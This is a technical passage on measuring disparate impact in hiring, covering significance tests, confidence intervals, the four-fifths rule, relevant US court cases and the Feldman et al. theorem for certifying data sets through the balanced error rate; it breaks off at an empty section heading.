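If men and women had the same chance, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up about 29 percent of the time. The conventional limit is 5 percent, which corresponds to a z of 1.96. The larger employer's gap is half as wide, but its standard error is about 0.01, so z is about 5. With equal chances, a gap at least that large would turn up less than once in a million samples.

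A z score mixes the size of the gap with the size of the sample, so it helps to calculate a confidence interval as well, which is a range of true ratios compatible with the data. Analysts usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit, and taking the logarithm evens out this lopsidedness. The ends of the 95 percent interval are

$$\ln\frac{p_2}{p_1}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_2}-\frac{1}{n_2}+\frac{1}{x_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}}$$

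and the exponential function turns them back into ratios. For the smaller employer, ln 0.75 is −0.288 and the square root is 0.277. The ends are therefore −0.830 and 0.255, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.44 to 1.29. Women may have had less than half the men's chance of selection, or a considerably better one. For the larger employer the interval runs from 0.86 to 0.94, which is entirely below 1 but also entirely above 0.8.

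The psychologists Morris and Lobsenz proposed an interval for the impact ratio in 2000. In later simulations, it was less accurate in small samples, and an adjustment of 0.5 helped. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) reviews similar methods for housing, where the same quantity is called the "disparity ratio".

The largest terms under the square root are usually $1/x_1$ and $1/x_2$, so a large applicant pool does little to narrow the interval if the employer selects few people. If an employer selects 20 of 1,000 men and 15 of 1,000 women, the ratio is still 0.75, but the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.46, wider than it was with 50 applicants in each group.

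### Fisher's exact test

The z test relies on an approximation that becomes inaccurate when the counts are small. A common rule of thumb is to switch to Fisher's exact test if the expected number of people selected or rejected in either group is below five. Fisher's test takes the size of each group and the total number selected as fixed, then calculates how often choosing that many people at random would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one.

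In *Disparate Statistics*, an analysis of how courts use these methods, Tobia (2017) imagines ten applicants, five from each of two groups, and a hiring test that only three pass. Of the 120 possible sets of three people, ten come entirely from the first group and ten entirely from the second, so chance alone would produce a one-sided result 17 percent of the time. The z statistic for such a result is 2.07, which would wrongly be treated as significant. Under Fisher's test, no outcome can be significant with these numbers. But as Tobia points out, every outcome fails the four-fifths rule, because even a two-to-one split gives a ratio of 0.5.

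The choice of test can also change the result in a borderline case. In another of Tobia's examples, with 45 white and 55 Black applicants, Fisher's test gives a probability of 0.049, just below the usual limit of 0.05. A chi-square test, which for two groups is equivalent to the z test, gives 0.079. An auditor should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

### How often the rule is wrong

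The four-fifths rule can flag a disparity when the groups have equal chances, or miss one when their chances differ. In 1979 the journal *Management Science* published two papers on these errors. The EEOCC in their titles is the council that coordinated the federal agencies. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* gave error rates for two and three groups across a range of true pass rates, and both kinds of error were large in many situations. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* provided a model for calculating the exact error rates when the employer decides in advance how many people to select.

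If two groups of 50 people each have a true selection rate of 35 percent, chance alone will put one group's rate below four-fifths of the other's in about 40 percent of samples. With 500 people in each group, this happens about 1 percent of the time. More groups make false alarms more likely. With ten groups of 50 and the same true rate, the lowest observed rate will typically be little more than half the highest.

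Suppose the true rates are 40 and 28 percent, a ratio of 0.70. With 50 people in each group, the rule will miss the disparity about a third of the time because the observed ratio will be 0.8 or higher. The z test will miss it about three-quarters of the time, but it produces a false alarm in only about 5 percent of samples when the groups have equal chances.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers selecting in two stages from pools of 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants. In their first study, majority and minority applicants had identical score distributions, so any finding of adverse impact was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12 percent of them from the minority, and pass rates of 10 or 30 percent on the selection measures, the 80 percent rule gave false alarms 10 to 35 percent of the time.

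A simpler one-stage case gives a similar figure. Suppose an employer picks 20 people at random from 200 applicants, 24 of whom are minority applicants. About 27 percent of the time, it will hire at most one minority applicant, which puts the minority's ratio below 0.8. If it hires two, the ratio is 0.81, which passes the 80 percent rule.

Roth and colleagues then added a significance test whenever the ratio fell below 0.8, using Fisher's test for the two smaller pools and chi-square for the largest. This removed many false alarms. Their second study used realistic group differences taken from earlier research on selection. Simulated employers who gave a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview broke the four-fifths rule about 75 percent of the time. Adding a significance test again reduced the number of violations flagged, but this is not clearly an improvement, because the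 groups' scores in these simulations really differed.

A significance test can miss a large difference in hiring rates. If the employer with 24 minority applicants hired none of them, Fisher's test would still not reach the 5 percent level. In *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared several tests to find the most effective one. They concluded that significance testing was of limited value in small samples because it had low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real difference. This supports the agencies' refusal to make significance the basic standard, but the simulations also show how much the agencies needed their exception for small numbers.

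### "Two or three standard deviations"

American courts have relied on significance tests since 1977, when the Supreme Court decided *Castaneda v. Partida*. The case concerned grand juries in a Texas county whose population was about 79 percent Mexican American. Of 870 people summoned over 11 years, 339 were Mexican American, although a random draw would have produced about 688. In a footnote, the Court said that social scientists would doubt that a draw was random if the gap was "greater than two or three standard deviations". Courts use "standard deviation" for what statisticians call the standard error, so the number of standard deviations is z. In *Castaneda* it was about 29, far above either threshold.

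The Court applied the same test to teacher hiring later that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, and held that "gross statistical disparities" could alone establish a prima facie case. Both cases concerned intentional discrimination, but judges also adopted the phrase "greater than two or three standard deviations" in disparate impact cases. In the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Judge William Kayatta noted that the wording is odd, since every number greater than two or three is greater than two. Most federal courts have settled on 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 5 percent significance level.

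The Supreme Court has never made this a fixed rule. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a Black bank teller challenged promotion decisions based on supervisors' subjective judgement. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing on this point for four of the eight participating justices, declined to adopt a "rigid mathematical formula". She wrote that a disparity must be substantial enough to support an inference that the practice caused it, and that courts should judge this case by case. Employers can read "substantial" as requiring a large gap, while plaintiffs can read it as requiring only strong evidence.

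Judges have also misunderstood what significance tests measure. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, quote *Palmer v. Shultz*, a 1987 D.C. Circuit decision that endorsed the 5 percent level and two-tailed tests, which count gaps in either direction. The court sensibly distinguished unlawful discrimination, a legitimate factor, and chance as possible causes of a disparity. But it also wrote that statistics can reveal "the probability that the disparity is merely a random deviation". A significance test instead gives the probability of a gap at least this large if chance is the only cause.

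The two numbers can differ widely. Suppose 900 of 1,000 employers give both groups equal chances and the other 100 do not. If each employer's sample is so small that the z test detects a real disparity a quarter of the time, a test at the 5 percent level will flag about 25 of the 100 and, by chance, about 45 of the 900. Nearly two-thirds of the significant results will be false alarms.

Another difficulty is that employers do not select people by lottery. Cascio and Aguinis argue that no test would be necessary if an employer used a procedure only once and nobody wanted to generalise, because the selection rates would simply be different. A test is useful when the employer will use the procedure again and someone wants to know whether the gap will persist, as is the case with most hiring software. A fixed model gives the same application the same score every time, so chance mainly affects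 who applies.

### Jones v. City of Boston

The Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (1.3 percent), compared with 30 of about 10,800 tests on white officers and cadets (just under 0.3 percent). Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them officers the department had fired, sued. They denied using cocaine and said the test gave false positives on hair types common among Black people.

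Nearly 99 percent of the Black officers' tests and more than 99 percent of the white officers' tests were negative, so the ratio of pass rates was 0.99. The department argued that a disparity must be practically significant, meaning large enough to matter, and that a disparity satisfying the four-fifths rule was too small to qualify. The trial court agreed. But the difference over the eight years was 7.14 standard deviations, and it was statistically significant in at least three individual years. The appeals court reversed, holding that plaintiffs need not show practical significance to make a prima facie case.

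The First Circuit conceded that the department's position had some merit. If someone flips a coin a million times and gets 50.1 percent tails, the result is statistically significant but amounts to one extra tail per thousand flips. The Uniform Guidelines mention practical as well as statistical significance. A very small disparity is also unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and an employer who tries to remove it may make things worse.

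The court found that nobody had a workable definition of practical significance. Under the four-fifths rule, a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers could fire 90 Black officers and no white officers without a violation, because 82 percent of the Black officers would keep their jobs. If the analyst compared firing rates instead, firing one Black officer and no white officers would violate the rule. The court added that the seriousness of the outcome matters as well as its frequency. A small difference in scores on one part of a promotion test does less harm than a small difference in who is fired as a drug user.

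Kayatta also argued that the later steps of a disparate impact claim would filter out most trivial cases. For example, plaintiffs who propose an alternative practice must prove with the same statistical confidence that it would have a smaller impact, which is difficult when the original impact is slight. If the practice serves no business need, he saw no reason to keep it just because it harms few people. This is a good answer for cases that go to trial, but it is less reassuring to an employer who must pay for a defence. Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, objects that companies may have to spend heavily to look for very small deviations.

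The department tested many of the same people every year, so the results were not independent, and a z score calculated as if they were may be too high. The court refused to consider this problem because the department had raised it too late and had not shown how much difference it made. The same problem can arise with hiring software if one person applies for 20 jobs and the auditor counts that person as 20 applicants.

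### The split between the appeals courts

Tobia used the cases Ko catalogued in *Big Enough To Matter* to count where the federal appeals courts stood in 2017 on requiring practical significance. The First, Third and Tenth Circuits opposed the requirement. The Second, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh endorsed it, and the Seventh, Eighth and D.C. Circuits had no clear precedent.

Tobia warns that the disagreement may be narrower than this count suggests, because courts use "practical significance" in two senses. It can mean that the gap is big enough to matter, or that the evidence shows there is a real gap at all. The judge in a 1978 Virginia case, for example, used the second sense in holding that a statistically significant result lacked practical significance, because moving two people from the failing group to the passing group would have made it statistically insignificant.

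In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), the Fifth Circuit dismissed a gap of 4.5 percentage points as too small because it had already found 7.1 points insufficient in an earlier case. But about 95 percent of candidates had passed, and at that pass rate a 4.5-point gap means that one group fails at least about twice as often as the other. The same gap between pass rates of 50 and 45.5 percent would be far less striking, so a limit in percentage points is no more consistent than a limit on the ratio.

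### Both tests, either test, or an interval

With an algorithm, the sample may be large enough to make almost any gap statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim warn that a test with enough data will detect small, idiosyncratic biases that may not warrant legal action. If a model selects 50 percent of a million men and 49.8 percent of a million women, the gap is significant (z = 2.8), but the ratio is 0.996.

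Peresie (2009), in *Toward a Coherent Test for Disparate Impact Discrimination*, argues that courts should combine the significance test and the four-fifths rule. The significance test helps to show that the practice caused the disparity, and the four-fifths rule helps to show that the disparity is large enough to matter. She objects that judges now choose between the two tests, which often give opposite answers, and may pick the one that gives the outcome they prefer. Eissenstat also wants courts to require practical significance, and suggests a 10 percent rule to measure it uniformly.

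Tobia would leave magnitude out of the prima facie case. Title VII refers to a practice that "causes a disparate impact" and sets no minimum size, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court described this step as a showing of a significant statistical disparity "and nothing more". He would consider magnitude at the second step, where the employer must show that the practice is useful enough to justify its effect. Under section 4D of the Guidelines, agencies will generally not regard a ratio above four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so Tobia is less convincing when he says that the Guidelines never advise rejecting a claim because of such a ratio.

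Some courts have in effect accepted either test, statistical significance or the four-fifths rule. The First Circuit relied on significance even though the ratio was 0.99. In a case about promotions in the Akron, Ohio, fire department, a court accepted a violation of the four-fifths rule even though Fulcrum (2013), a consultancy, found no statistically significant relationship between race and promotion to lieutenant.

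The choice between "both" and "either" affects small and large employers differently. With 50 people in each group and moderate selection rates, any significant gap also has a ratio well below 0.8, so under a "both" standard the outcome depends on the significance test. With 5,000 in each group, any gap with a ratio below 0.8 is also significant, so the outcome depends on the ratio. Under an "either" standard, the outcome depends on the ratio for small employers, which exposes them to the four-fifths rule's frequent false alarms, and on the significance test for large employers, which makes them answerable for trivial gaps.

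Another approach is to set a margin and compare it with the confidence interval. This is close to the "minimum-effect" tests that the psychologists Murphy and Jacobs recommended in 2012 as one way to combine size and significance. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the gap is zero, while a minimum-effect test starts from the assumption that it is negligible. With a margin of 0.8, the results look like this:

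| Selected | Ratio | z | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 and 15 of 50 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.44 to 1.29 | Too little data |
| 200 of 500 and 150 of 500 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 0.63 to 0.89 | A disparity, on either side of 0.8 |
| 2,000 of 5,000 and 1,500 of 5,000 | 0.75 | 10.5 | 0.71 to 0.79 | A disparity beyond the margin |
| 2,500 of 5,000 and 2,250 of 5,000 | 0.90 | 5.0 | 0.86 to 0.94 | A disparity within the margin |
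| 500,000 of 1 million and 498,000 of 1 million | 0.996 | 2.8 | 0.993 to 0.999 | A disparity close to zero |

A confidence interval for the ratio is the most informative of these options for an audit, because it distinguishes a small employer with too little data to estimate the gap precisely from a large one whose gap is known to be modest. A court would still have to decide which side loses when the interval includes 0.8.

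Whether a ratio falls within the margin also depends on which outcome the analyst compares. In Boston, the interval for the ratio of pass rates runs from about 0.986 to 0.993, well within a margin of 0.8. The interval for the ratio of positive tests runs from about 3 to 7, even before any allowance for repeated testing of the same officers. An analyst should therefore choose both the outcome and the margin before looking at the data.

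## The Feldman theorem: from predicting group membership to certifying a data set

An impact ratio describes decisions already made. Before hiring software is first used, an auditor has no selection rates to compare, and the vendor may refuse to let anyone inspect the software. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, December 2014; conference version August 2015) proposed testing the data that the software uses. The idea is that if nobody can work out applicants' sex, for example, from the application data, no rule that uses only those data can select men and women at very different rates.

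### Alice, Bob and the data set

In Feldman and colleagues' setup, Alice is an employer whose algorithm decides whom to hire. Bob must verify that the algorithm does not have disparate impact, but he cannot see the algorithm. He has only a data set $D=(X,Y,C)$. For each person, $X$ is the protected attribute (1 for the majority, 0 for the minority), $Y$ is all the other recorded information, and $C$ is a decision, YES or NO.

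Let $p_0$ be the share of the minority with a YES and $p_1$ the corresponding share of the majority. Under the paper's Definition 1.1, quoted earlier, a data set has disparate impact if $p_0/p_1\le 0.8$. "Disparate impact" here means only a low ratio, which is not its legal meaning. The rates are calculated directly from the data set, and the definition does not account for statistical significance or any wider population, a limitation stated in a footnote.

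Bob can check the recorded decisions with a calculator, but the certification problem is harder because he must guarantee that any algorithm that uses $Y$ to predict some outcome $C'$ will be free of disparate impact, even if $C'$ is not the outcome $C$ recorded in the data set. For example, $C$ might record whom a firm hired last year, while Alice wants to predict whom to promote next year. A guarantee for every algorithm would cover Alice's too, so she could keep hers secret. The paper's second problem is how to repair data that fail certification.

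The guarantee covers only algorithms whose sole input is $Y$. Feldman and colleagues assume that Alice is not secretly using $X$, although they concede that a lying Alice might be more plausible. They take *Griggs* to show that it makes no practical difference whether she uses $X$ itself or a proxy with the same effect. The harm to applicants is the same either way, but the difference matters for the certificate. If $Y$ contains no good proxy for sex, Bob will certify the data, and Alice could still look up each applicant's sex and reject all the women, or buy information that Bob never saw. Bob therefore needs a way to confirm which data the algorithm uses, even though he doesn't need to see the algorithm itself.

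*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) instead has a data producer clean the data and pass only the cleaned version to a data user, who makes the decisions. A regulator receives the fairness guarantees. This arrangement limits what the user can do with the original records but cannot stop the user from finding information elsewhere.

### The balanced error rate

Bob needs a measure of how well anyone could predict $X$ from $Y$. Ordinary accuracy is a poor choice. If 90 percent of applicants are men, a predictor that always answers "man" is right 90 percent of the time and has learned nothing. The balanced error rate (BER) avoids this by calculating the error rate for each group separately and averaging the two. For a predictor $f$,

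$$\text{BER}(f)=\frac{\Pr(f(Y)=0\mid X=1)+\Pr(f(Y)=1\mid X=0)}{2}$$

Always answering "man" misclassifies none of the men and all of the women, so its BER is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. A perfect predictor has a BER of 0. A predictor with a BER above 0.5 is also informative, because reversing all its guesses would turn a BER of 0.6, for example, into 0.4. The lowest achievable BER is therefore never above 0.5.

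Feldman and colleagues call $X$ "$\epsilon$-predictable" from $Y$ if some predictor has a BER of $\epsilon$ or less. If none does, they call the data set "$\epsilon$-fair". They chose the BER over the impact ratio because Bob can adapt standard machine-learning methods to minimise it. They could also have used the impact ratio directly, since its reciprocal is the positive likelihood ratio, a standard measure of diagnostic tests.

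### The theorem and its proof

The proof treats a hiring decision as a guess about group membership. Suppose Bob knows only whom the employer selected. He guesses that everyone selected belongs to the majority and everyone rejected belongs to the minority. He is wrong about the majority applicants whom the employer rejected, a share of $1-p_1$, and about the minority applicants whom it selected, a share of $p_0$. His error rate is

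$$\text{BER}=\frac{(1-p_1)+p_0}{2}=\frac{1+p_0-p_1}{2}$$

In the federal agencies' example, the employer hired 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. Bob could learn a good deal about applicants' race from these decisions alone. He would mislabel the 32 rejected white applicants (40 percent) and the 12 hired Black applicants (30 percent), for a BER of 0.35.

Now suppose the ratio is 0.8 or less, so that $p_1\ge p_0/0.8=1.25\,p_0$. Writing $b$ for the minority's selection rate $p_0$ and substituting gives

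$$\text{BER}\le\frac{1+b-1.25\,b}{2}=\frac12-\frac{b}{8}$$

Any rule with disparate impact therefore lets Bob predict group membership with a BER of at most $1/2-b/8$. In the agencies' example, $b$ is 0.3, so the limit is 0.4625, and Bob's BER of 0.35 is below it.

The same steps work for any threshold $t$ in place of 0.8:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_1}\le t\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\text{BER}\le\frac12-\frac{b}{2}\left(\frac1t-1\right)$$

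A stricter threshold of 0.9 gives $1/2-b/18$, and a looser 0.5 gives $1/2-b/2$. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) proved this general version in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*. They state it for one classifier at a time, using that classifier's own selection rate.

The converse starts with a predictor and turns it into a hiring rule. Suppose Bob has a predictor $f$ that mistakes a share $b$ of the minority for majority members and has a BER of at most $1/2-b/8$. Alice could hire exactly the people whom $f$ labels as majority. She would then select a share $b$ of the minority. Rearranging the formula for the BER gives her selection rate for the majority:

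$$p_1=1+b-2\,\text{BER}\ \ge\ 1+b-1+\frac{b}{4}=1.25\,b$$

The ratio is at most $b/(1.25\,b)=0.8$, so her rule has disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues combine the two directions in their Theorem 4.1, which states that a data set is $(1/2-b/8)$-predictable if and only if it admits disparate impact, where $b$ is the fraction of the minority selected.

They also give the argument as a picture. Every rule is a point in a square, with the minority's selection rate on the horizontal axis and the majority's on the vertical. Rules with the same impact ratio lie on a straight line through the corner where both rates are zero, while those with the same BER lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. Lines of the two kinds cross at a single point, so one value of the BER matches a ratio of 0.8 at only one selection rate, which is why $b$ appears in the formula.

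Feldman and colleagues call the guess in their proof extremely weak and suggest that a better classifier might give a stronger relationship. On some data sets it would, because Bob could use the rest of $Y$ along with the decision. But the general limit of $1/2-b/8$ cannot be improved. If $Y$ contains a single yes-or-no item and Alice hires everyone with a yes, Bob can learn nothing more from $Y$ than from her decisions.

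### How far apart the two groups' data are

For a certificate, Bob needs the lowest BER that any predictor could achieve. His best strategy is to look at each possible record and guess the group in which it is more common. Suppose $Y$ contains only the district where each applicant lives:

| District | Share of majority | Share of minority | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 15% | 5% | 5% |
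| Centre | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| West | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Bob guesses "majority" in the east and "minority" in the west. In the centre both guesses are equally good, so suppose he chooses "majority" there. He is then wrong about 40 percent of the majority and 50 percent of the minority, and his BER is 0.45.

In each district he is wrong about the smaller of the two shares. Together these come to 90 percent, which is the overlap between the groups, and the BER is half of that. The remaining 10 percent is the total variation distance, or TV, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if the groups' data are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap at all. del Barrio and colleagues proved that the same relationship holds for any kind of data:

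$$\text{lowest BER}=\frac{1-\text{TV}}{2}$$

This gives a simple limit on every hiring rule. Bob can read any rule as a guess, and its BER cannot be below the lowest one. So $(1+p_0-p_1)/2$ is at least $(1-\text{TV})/2$, and therefore

$$p_1-p_0\le\text{TV}$$

The limit also applies to rules that favour the minority, because swapping YES and NO reverses the gap without changing its size. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) write the limit as 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1, where balanced accuracy is 1 minus the BER, and credit it to Feldman and colleagues and two later papers. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that every classifier will have equal selection rates only if the TV is zero.

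The two bell curves from the discussion of cut-offs overlap by about 80 percent, so the lowest BER for those scores is about 0.40, and no cut-off can produce a gap of more than about 20 percentage points. The widest gap in the table of cut-offs was 19.1 points.

### What a lowest BER of 0.45 guarantees

In the district example, the limit on the gap is 10 percentage points. But the four-fifths rule concerns a ratio, and the same gap can produce very different ratios. If a rule selects a share $p_0$ of the minority, it can select at most $p_0+0.10$ of the majority, so

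$$\frac{p_0}{p_1}\ge\frac{p_0}{p_0+0.10}$$

If Alice selects half of the minority, the ratio is at least 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, and she passes. If she selects 5 percent of the minority, the ratio can fall to 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. Both results can occur in the district data. If she hires everyone from the east and the centre, she selects 50 percent of the minority and 60 percent of the majority. If she hires everyone from the east alone, she selects 5 percent of the minority and 15 percent of the majority.

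The ratio is certain to exceed 0.8 only if the largest possible gap is less than a quarter of $p_0$. With a lowest BER of 0.45, Bob's certificate therefore covers only rules that select more than 40 percent of the minority. A rule that selects exactly 40 percent can have disparate impact. For example, if Alice hires everyone from the east and a random seven-ninths of those from the centre, she takes 40 percent of the minority and 50 percent of the majority. The ratio is then exactly 0.8, which counts as disparate impact under Definition 1.1.

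The same arithmetic for other values shows how close to a coin toss the best predictor has to be:

| Lowest BER | Largest gap | Guaranteed ratio if 50% of the minority is selected | Guaranteed ratio if 5% is selected | Certificate covers rules that select more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 points | 0.71 | 0.20 | 80% of the minority |
| 0.45 | 10 points | 0.83 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 0.48 | 4 points | 0.93 | 0.56 | 16% |
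| 0.49 | 2 points | 0.96 | 0.71 | 8% |
| 0.495 | 1 point | 0.98 | 0.83 | 4% |

The first row does not help Bob, because a rule that selects more than 80 percent of the minority passes on any data. It cannot select more than 100 percent of the majority. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove a result in the other direction. A rule whose BER is $\epsilon$ or less has an impact ratio of at most $2\epsilon$, at any selection rate. If someone can predict group membership with a BER of 0.40 or less, hiring according to that prediction breaks the four-fifths rule. A certificate can add information only if the lowest BER is between 0.40 and 0.50.

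Menon and Williamson also show that there is no such guarantee in the opposite direction, because a rule with a BER very close to 0.5 can still have a very low ratio. Their proof uses a rule that selects nobody, but the ratio for that rule is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A better example is a rule that selects 1 percent of the majority and none of the minority, which has a BER of 0.495 and a ratio of 0.

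### The selection rate belongs to the future classifier

Theorem 4.1 is worded as if $b$ were a property of the data set, and Feldman and colleagues treat it as one when they turn the theorem into a procedure. Bob trains a predictor of $X$, estimates $b$ from the data, and compares the predictor's BER with $1/2-b/8$. If the BER is higher and his predictor is the best possible, they conclude that no classifier on the data will have disparate impact.

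That conclusion does not follow. Suppose the district data come from a firm that hired half of each group last year. Then $b$ is 0.5 and the threshold is $1/2-0.5/8$, or 0.4375. The lowest BER is 0.45, which is above the threshold, so Bob certifies the data. Alice, who has far fewer vacancies, hires only from the east, and her ratio is 0.33. In the proof, $b$ is the selection rate of the rule that has disparate impact. Certification concerns rules that do not exist yet, which may select a much smaller share of the minority than last year's employer did.

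Using last year's rate can also lead Bob to reject a harmless data set. Suppose the data record only whether someone lives in the west, and 60 percent of the majority and 50 percent of the minority live elsewhere. The lowest BER is still 0.45. But no rule based on these data can have a ratio below 0.83, because the most unequal rule Alice can use is to hire only people who live outside the west. If last year's employer hired 5 percent of the minority, the threshold is about 0.494. Since 0.45 is below that threshold, Bob would wrongly report that the data admit disparate impact.

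The confusion persists in the 2020 review, which states that a classifier has disparate impact if and only if the protected attribute is predictable from the data at the matching level. Taken literally, this means that hiring by coin toss has disparate impact whenever someone else could predict race from the application forms. The version by del Barrio and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares each classifier's impact ratio with that classifier's own BER.

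Bob can therefore promise only that a rule using these data alone will not have disparate impact if it selects more than a stated share of the minority. That share is four times the TV, or $4(1-2\,\text{BER})$ with the lowest BER. When $b$ is uncertain, Feldman and colleagues suggest using the lowest value in its plausible range as a precaution. For future classifiers, Bob would need to ask Alice for the smallest share of the minority that she might ever select. If a first screening lets most applicants through, he may be able to certify the data. If she selects 2 percent of the minority, the lowest BER would have to be above 0.4975.

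Feldman and colleagues note that the bound becomes vacuous as $b$ falls to zero, and that a company could exploit this by interviewing, but not hiring, many applicants from the protected class, which would lower $b$ and make discrimination harder to detect. But that tactic would make discrimination easier to detect. Suppose a firm hires 50 of 100 majority applicants and 40 of 100 minority applicants. The ratio is 0.8, and reading the decisions as guesses of group membership gives a BER of 0.45. If the firm then interviews another 100 minority applicants and rejects them all, $b$ drops from 40 to 20 percent, but the ratio also drops to 0.4 and the BER to 0.35.

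The bound is weak when both groups' selection rates are low. An employer who selects 3 percent of the majority and 2 percent of the minority has a ratio of 0.67, but the BER of its decisions is 0.495, only 0.0025 below the threshold of 0.4975. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of that BER is about 0.0035, which is larger than the difference Bob is trying to detect.

### A certificate for every selection rate

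The problem comes from using a limit on a difference to control a ratio. Than (2026) makes the general point in *No-Free-Fairness* that a limit on the difference gives no meaningful limit on the ratio unless the underlying rates are known.

Menon and Williamson remove $b$ from the threshold by changing the measure of error. The BER gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake. For the four-fifths rule, they give a weight of 5/9 to mistaking a minority member for a majority member and 4/9 to the reverse mistake. When Bob reads a hiring rule as a guess, the weighted error is

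$$\frac{5}{9}\,p_0+\frac{4}{9}\,(1-p_1)$$

This is below 4/9 exactly when $5p_0$ is less than $4p_1$, that is, when the ratio is below 0.8. The threshold is the same at every selection rate. For a ratio threshold $t$ other than 0.8, the weights are $1/(1+t)$ and $t/(1+t)$.

A rule that selects nobody has a weighted error of exactly 4/9. Bob can therefore certify a data set for every selection rate if no predictor has a lower one. In the district example, hiring only from the east gives a weighted error of about 0.41, so the data correctly fail. If the data record only whether someone lives in the west, the lowest weighted error is 4/9 and the data pass. The two versions have the same lowest BER, so only the weighted error distinguishes them.

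This is the more accurate test for Bob's original problem, but few realistic data sets would pass it. To pass, a data set could have no combination of details in $Y$ that was more than 1.25 times as common in the majority as in the minority, however few people it described. The bell-curve scores fail because the ratio keeps falling as the cut-off rises. A certificate limited to higher selection rates is less ambitious, but Bob is more likely to be able to issue one.

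*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) also limits ratios directly, but for a particular decision procedure. Its measure, differential fairness, compares the probability of every outcome across every combination of protected attributes. Because it includes rejection rates as well as selection rates, it would register the disparity in the background check that 98 percent of white applicants and 90 percent of Black applicants passed. The result is a number on a sliding scale, where 0 means equal probabilities, rather than a pass or fail at 0.8.

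### Finding the best predictor

Every version of the certificate depends on the lowest error that anyone could achieve, but Bob only knows the error of the predictor he trained. If his predictor has a BER of 0.48 and the lowest possible BER is 0.45, he would announce that the certificate covers rules selecting more than 16 percent of the minority, when it only covers rules selecting more than 40 percent. A weak predictor therefore makes the data look safer than they are. Feldman and colleagues assume an optimal classifier at this step and present the dependence as an advantage, since better algorithms will also be better at detecting bias. They are right about detection, but someone could build a better predictor next year that shows a certificate Bob issues today to be wrong.

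The FARE method avoids the search by simplifying the data. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and whoever trains a classifier afterwards sees only each person's cell. The cells work like the three districts. Jovanović and colleagues can estimate how common each group is in every cell, add a margin for sampling error, and calculate a limit on the gap that holds with high probability for any classifier trained on the cells. These classifiers lose some accuracy because they can't distinguish between people in the same cell.

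In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. Their method uses one part of the data to learn a new representation of each person and to train an adversary, a model that tries to predict the protected attribute from that representation. It then measures the adversary's gap on the rest of the data and calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap. If the limit exceeds the user's maximum, the method returns "No Solution Found". The proof assumes an optimal adversary, but in practice Luo and colleagues train one they hope is close to optimal.

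Both methods limit the difference in selection rates rather than their ratio. A maximum gap of 0.10 again corresponds to a minimum BER of 0.45, and it guarantees compliance with the four-fifths rule only for classifiers that select more than 40 percent of the minority. For a classifier that selects 5 percent of the minority, the maximum gap would have to be below 0.0125 to guarantee this.

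## Running the certificate on real data

Feldman and colleagues give Bob this procedure for certifying a real data set:

1. Remove the protected attribute $X$ from the inputs and train a classifier to predict it from everything else, with the lowest BER possible.
2. Measure that classifier's BER, preferably on people left out of its training data.
3. Estimate $b$, the share of the minority that receives the favourable outcome, and calculate the threshold $1/2-b/8$.
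4. Certify the data if the measured BER is above the threshold.

If $b$ is 0.30, the threshold is 0.4625, so the data can be certified with a measured BER of 0.48 but not with one of 0.44. Feldman and colleagues take $b$ from the existing records, although it would be safer to use the smallest share that Alice might select.

### Training a predictor to minimise the BER

Feldman and colleagues adapt the support vector machine (SVM) to count both groups equally. An SVM is a standard method that fits a straight boundary between two groups with as wide a margin as possible. Each person on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, adds a penalty called the hinge loss, which grows with their distance from the margin on the correct side.

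Let $y_j$ be the row of numbers that describes person $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 for a majority member and −1 for a minority member. The adapted SVM chooses the coefficients $w$ and the offset $w_0$ to minimise

$$\frac12\|w\|^2+\frac{K}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{n}{2n_j}\,\max\{0,\;1-g_j(w\cdot y_j+w_0)\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $n_j$ is the number in person $j$'s group, and $K$ sets how much mistakes matter relative to a wide margin. The factor $n/2n_j$ is the only change from the usual SVM. With 90 men and 10 women, it gives each man a weight of about 0.56 and each woman a weight of 5, so each group has a total weight of 50. Standard software can solve the reweighted problem.

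The SVM minimises the hinge loss as a substitute for the BER, because minimising the BER is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time in every case. The SVM is also limited to straight boundaries. It will often find a good predictor, but Bob cannot be sure that it has found the best one.

### The 2015 experiment

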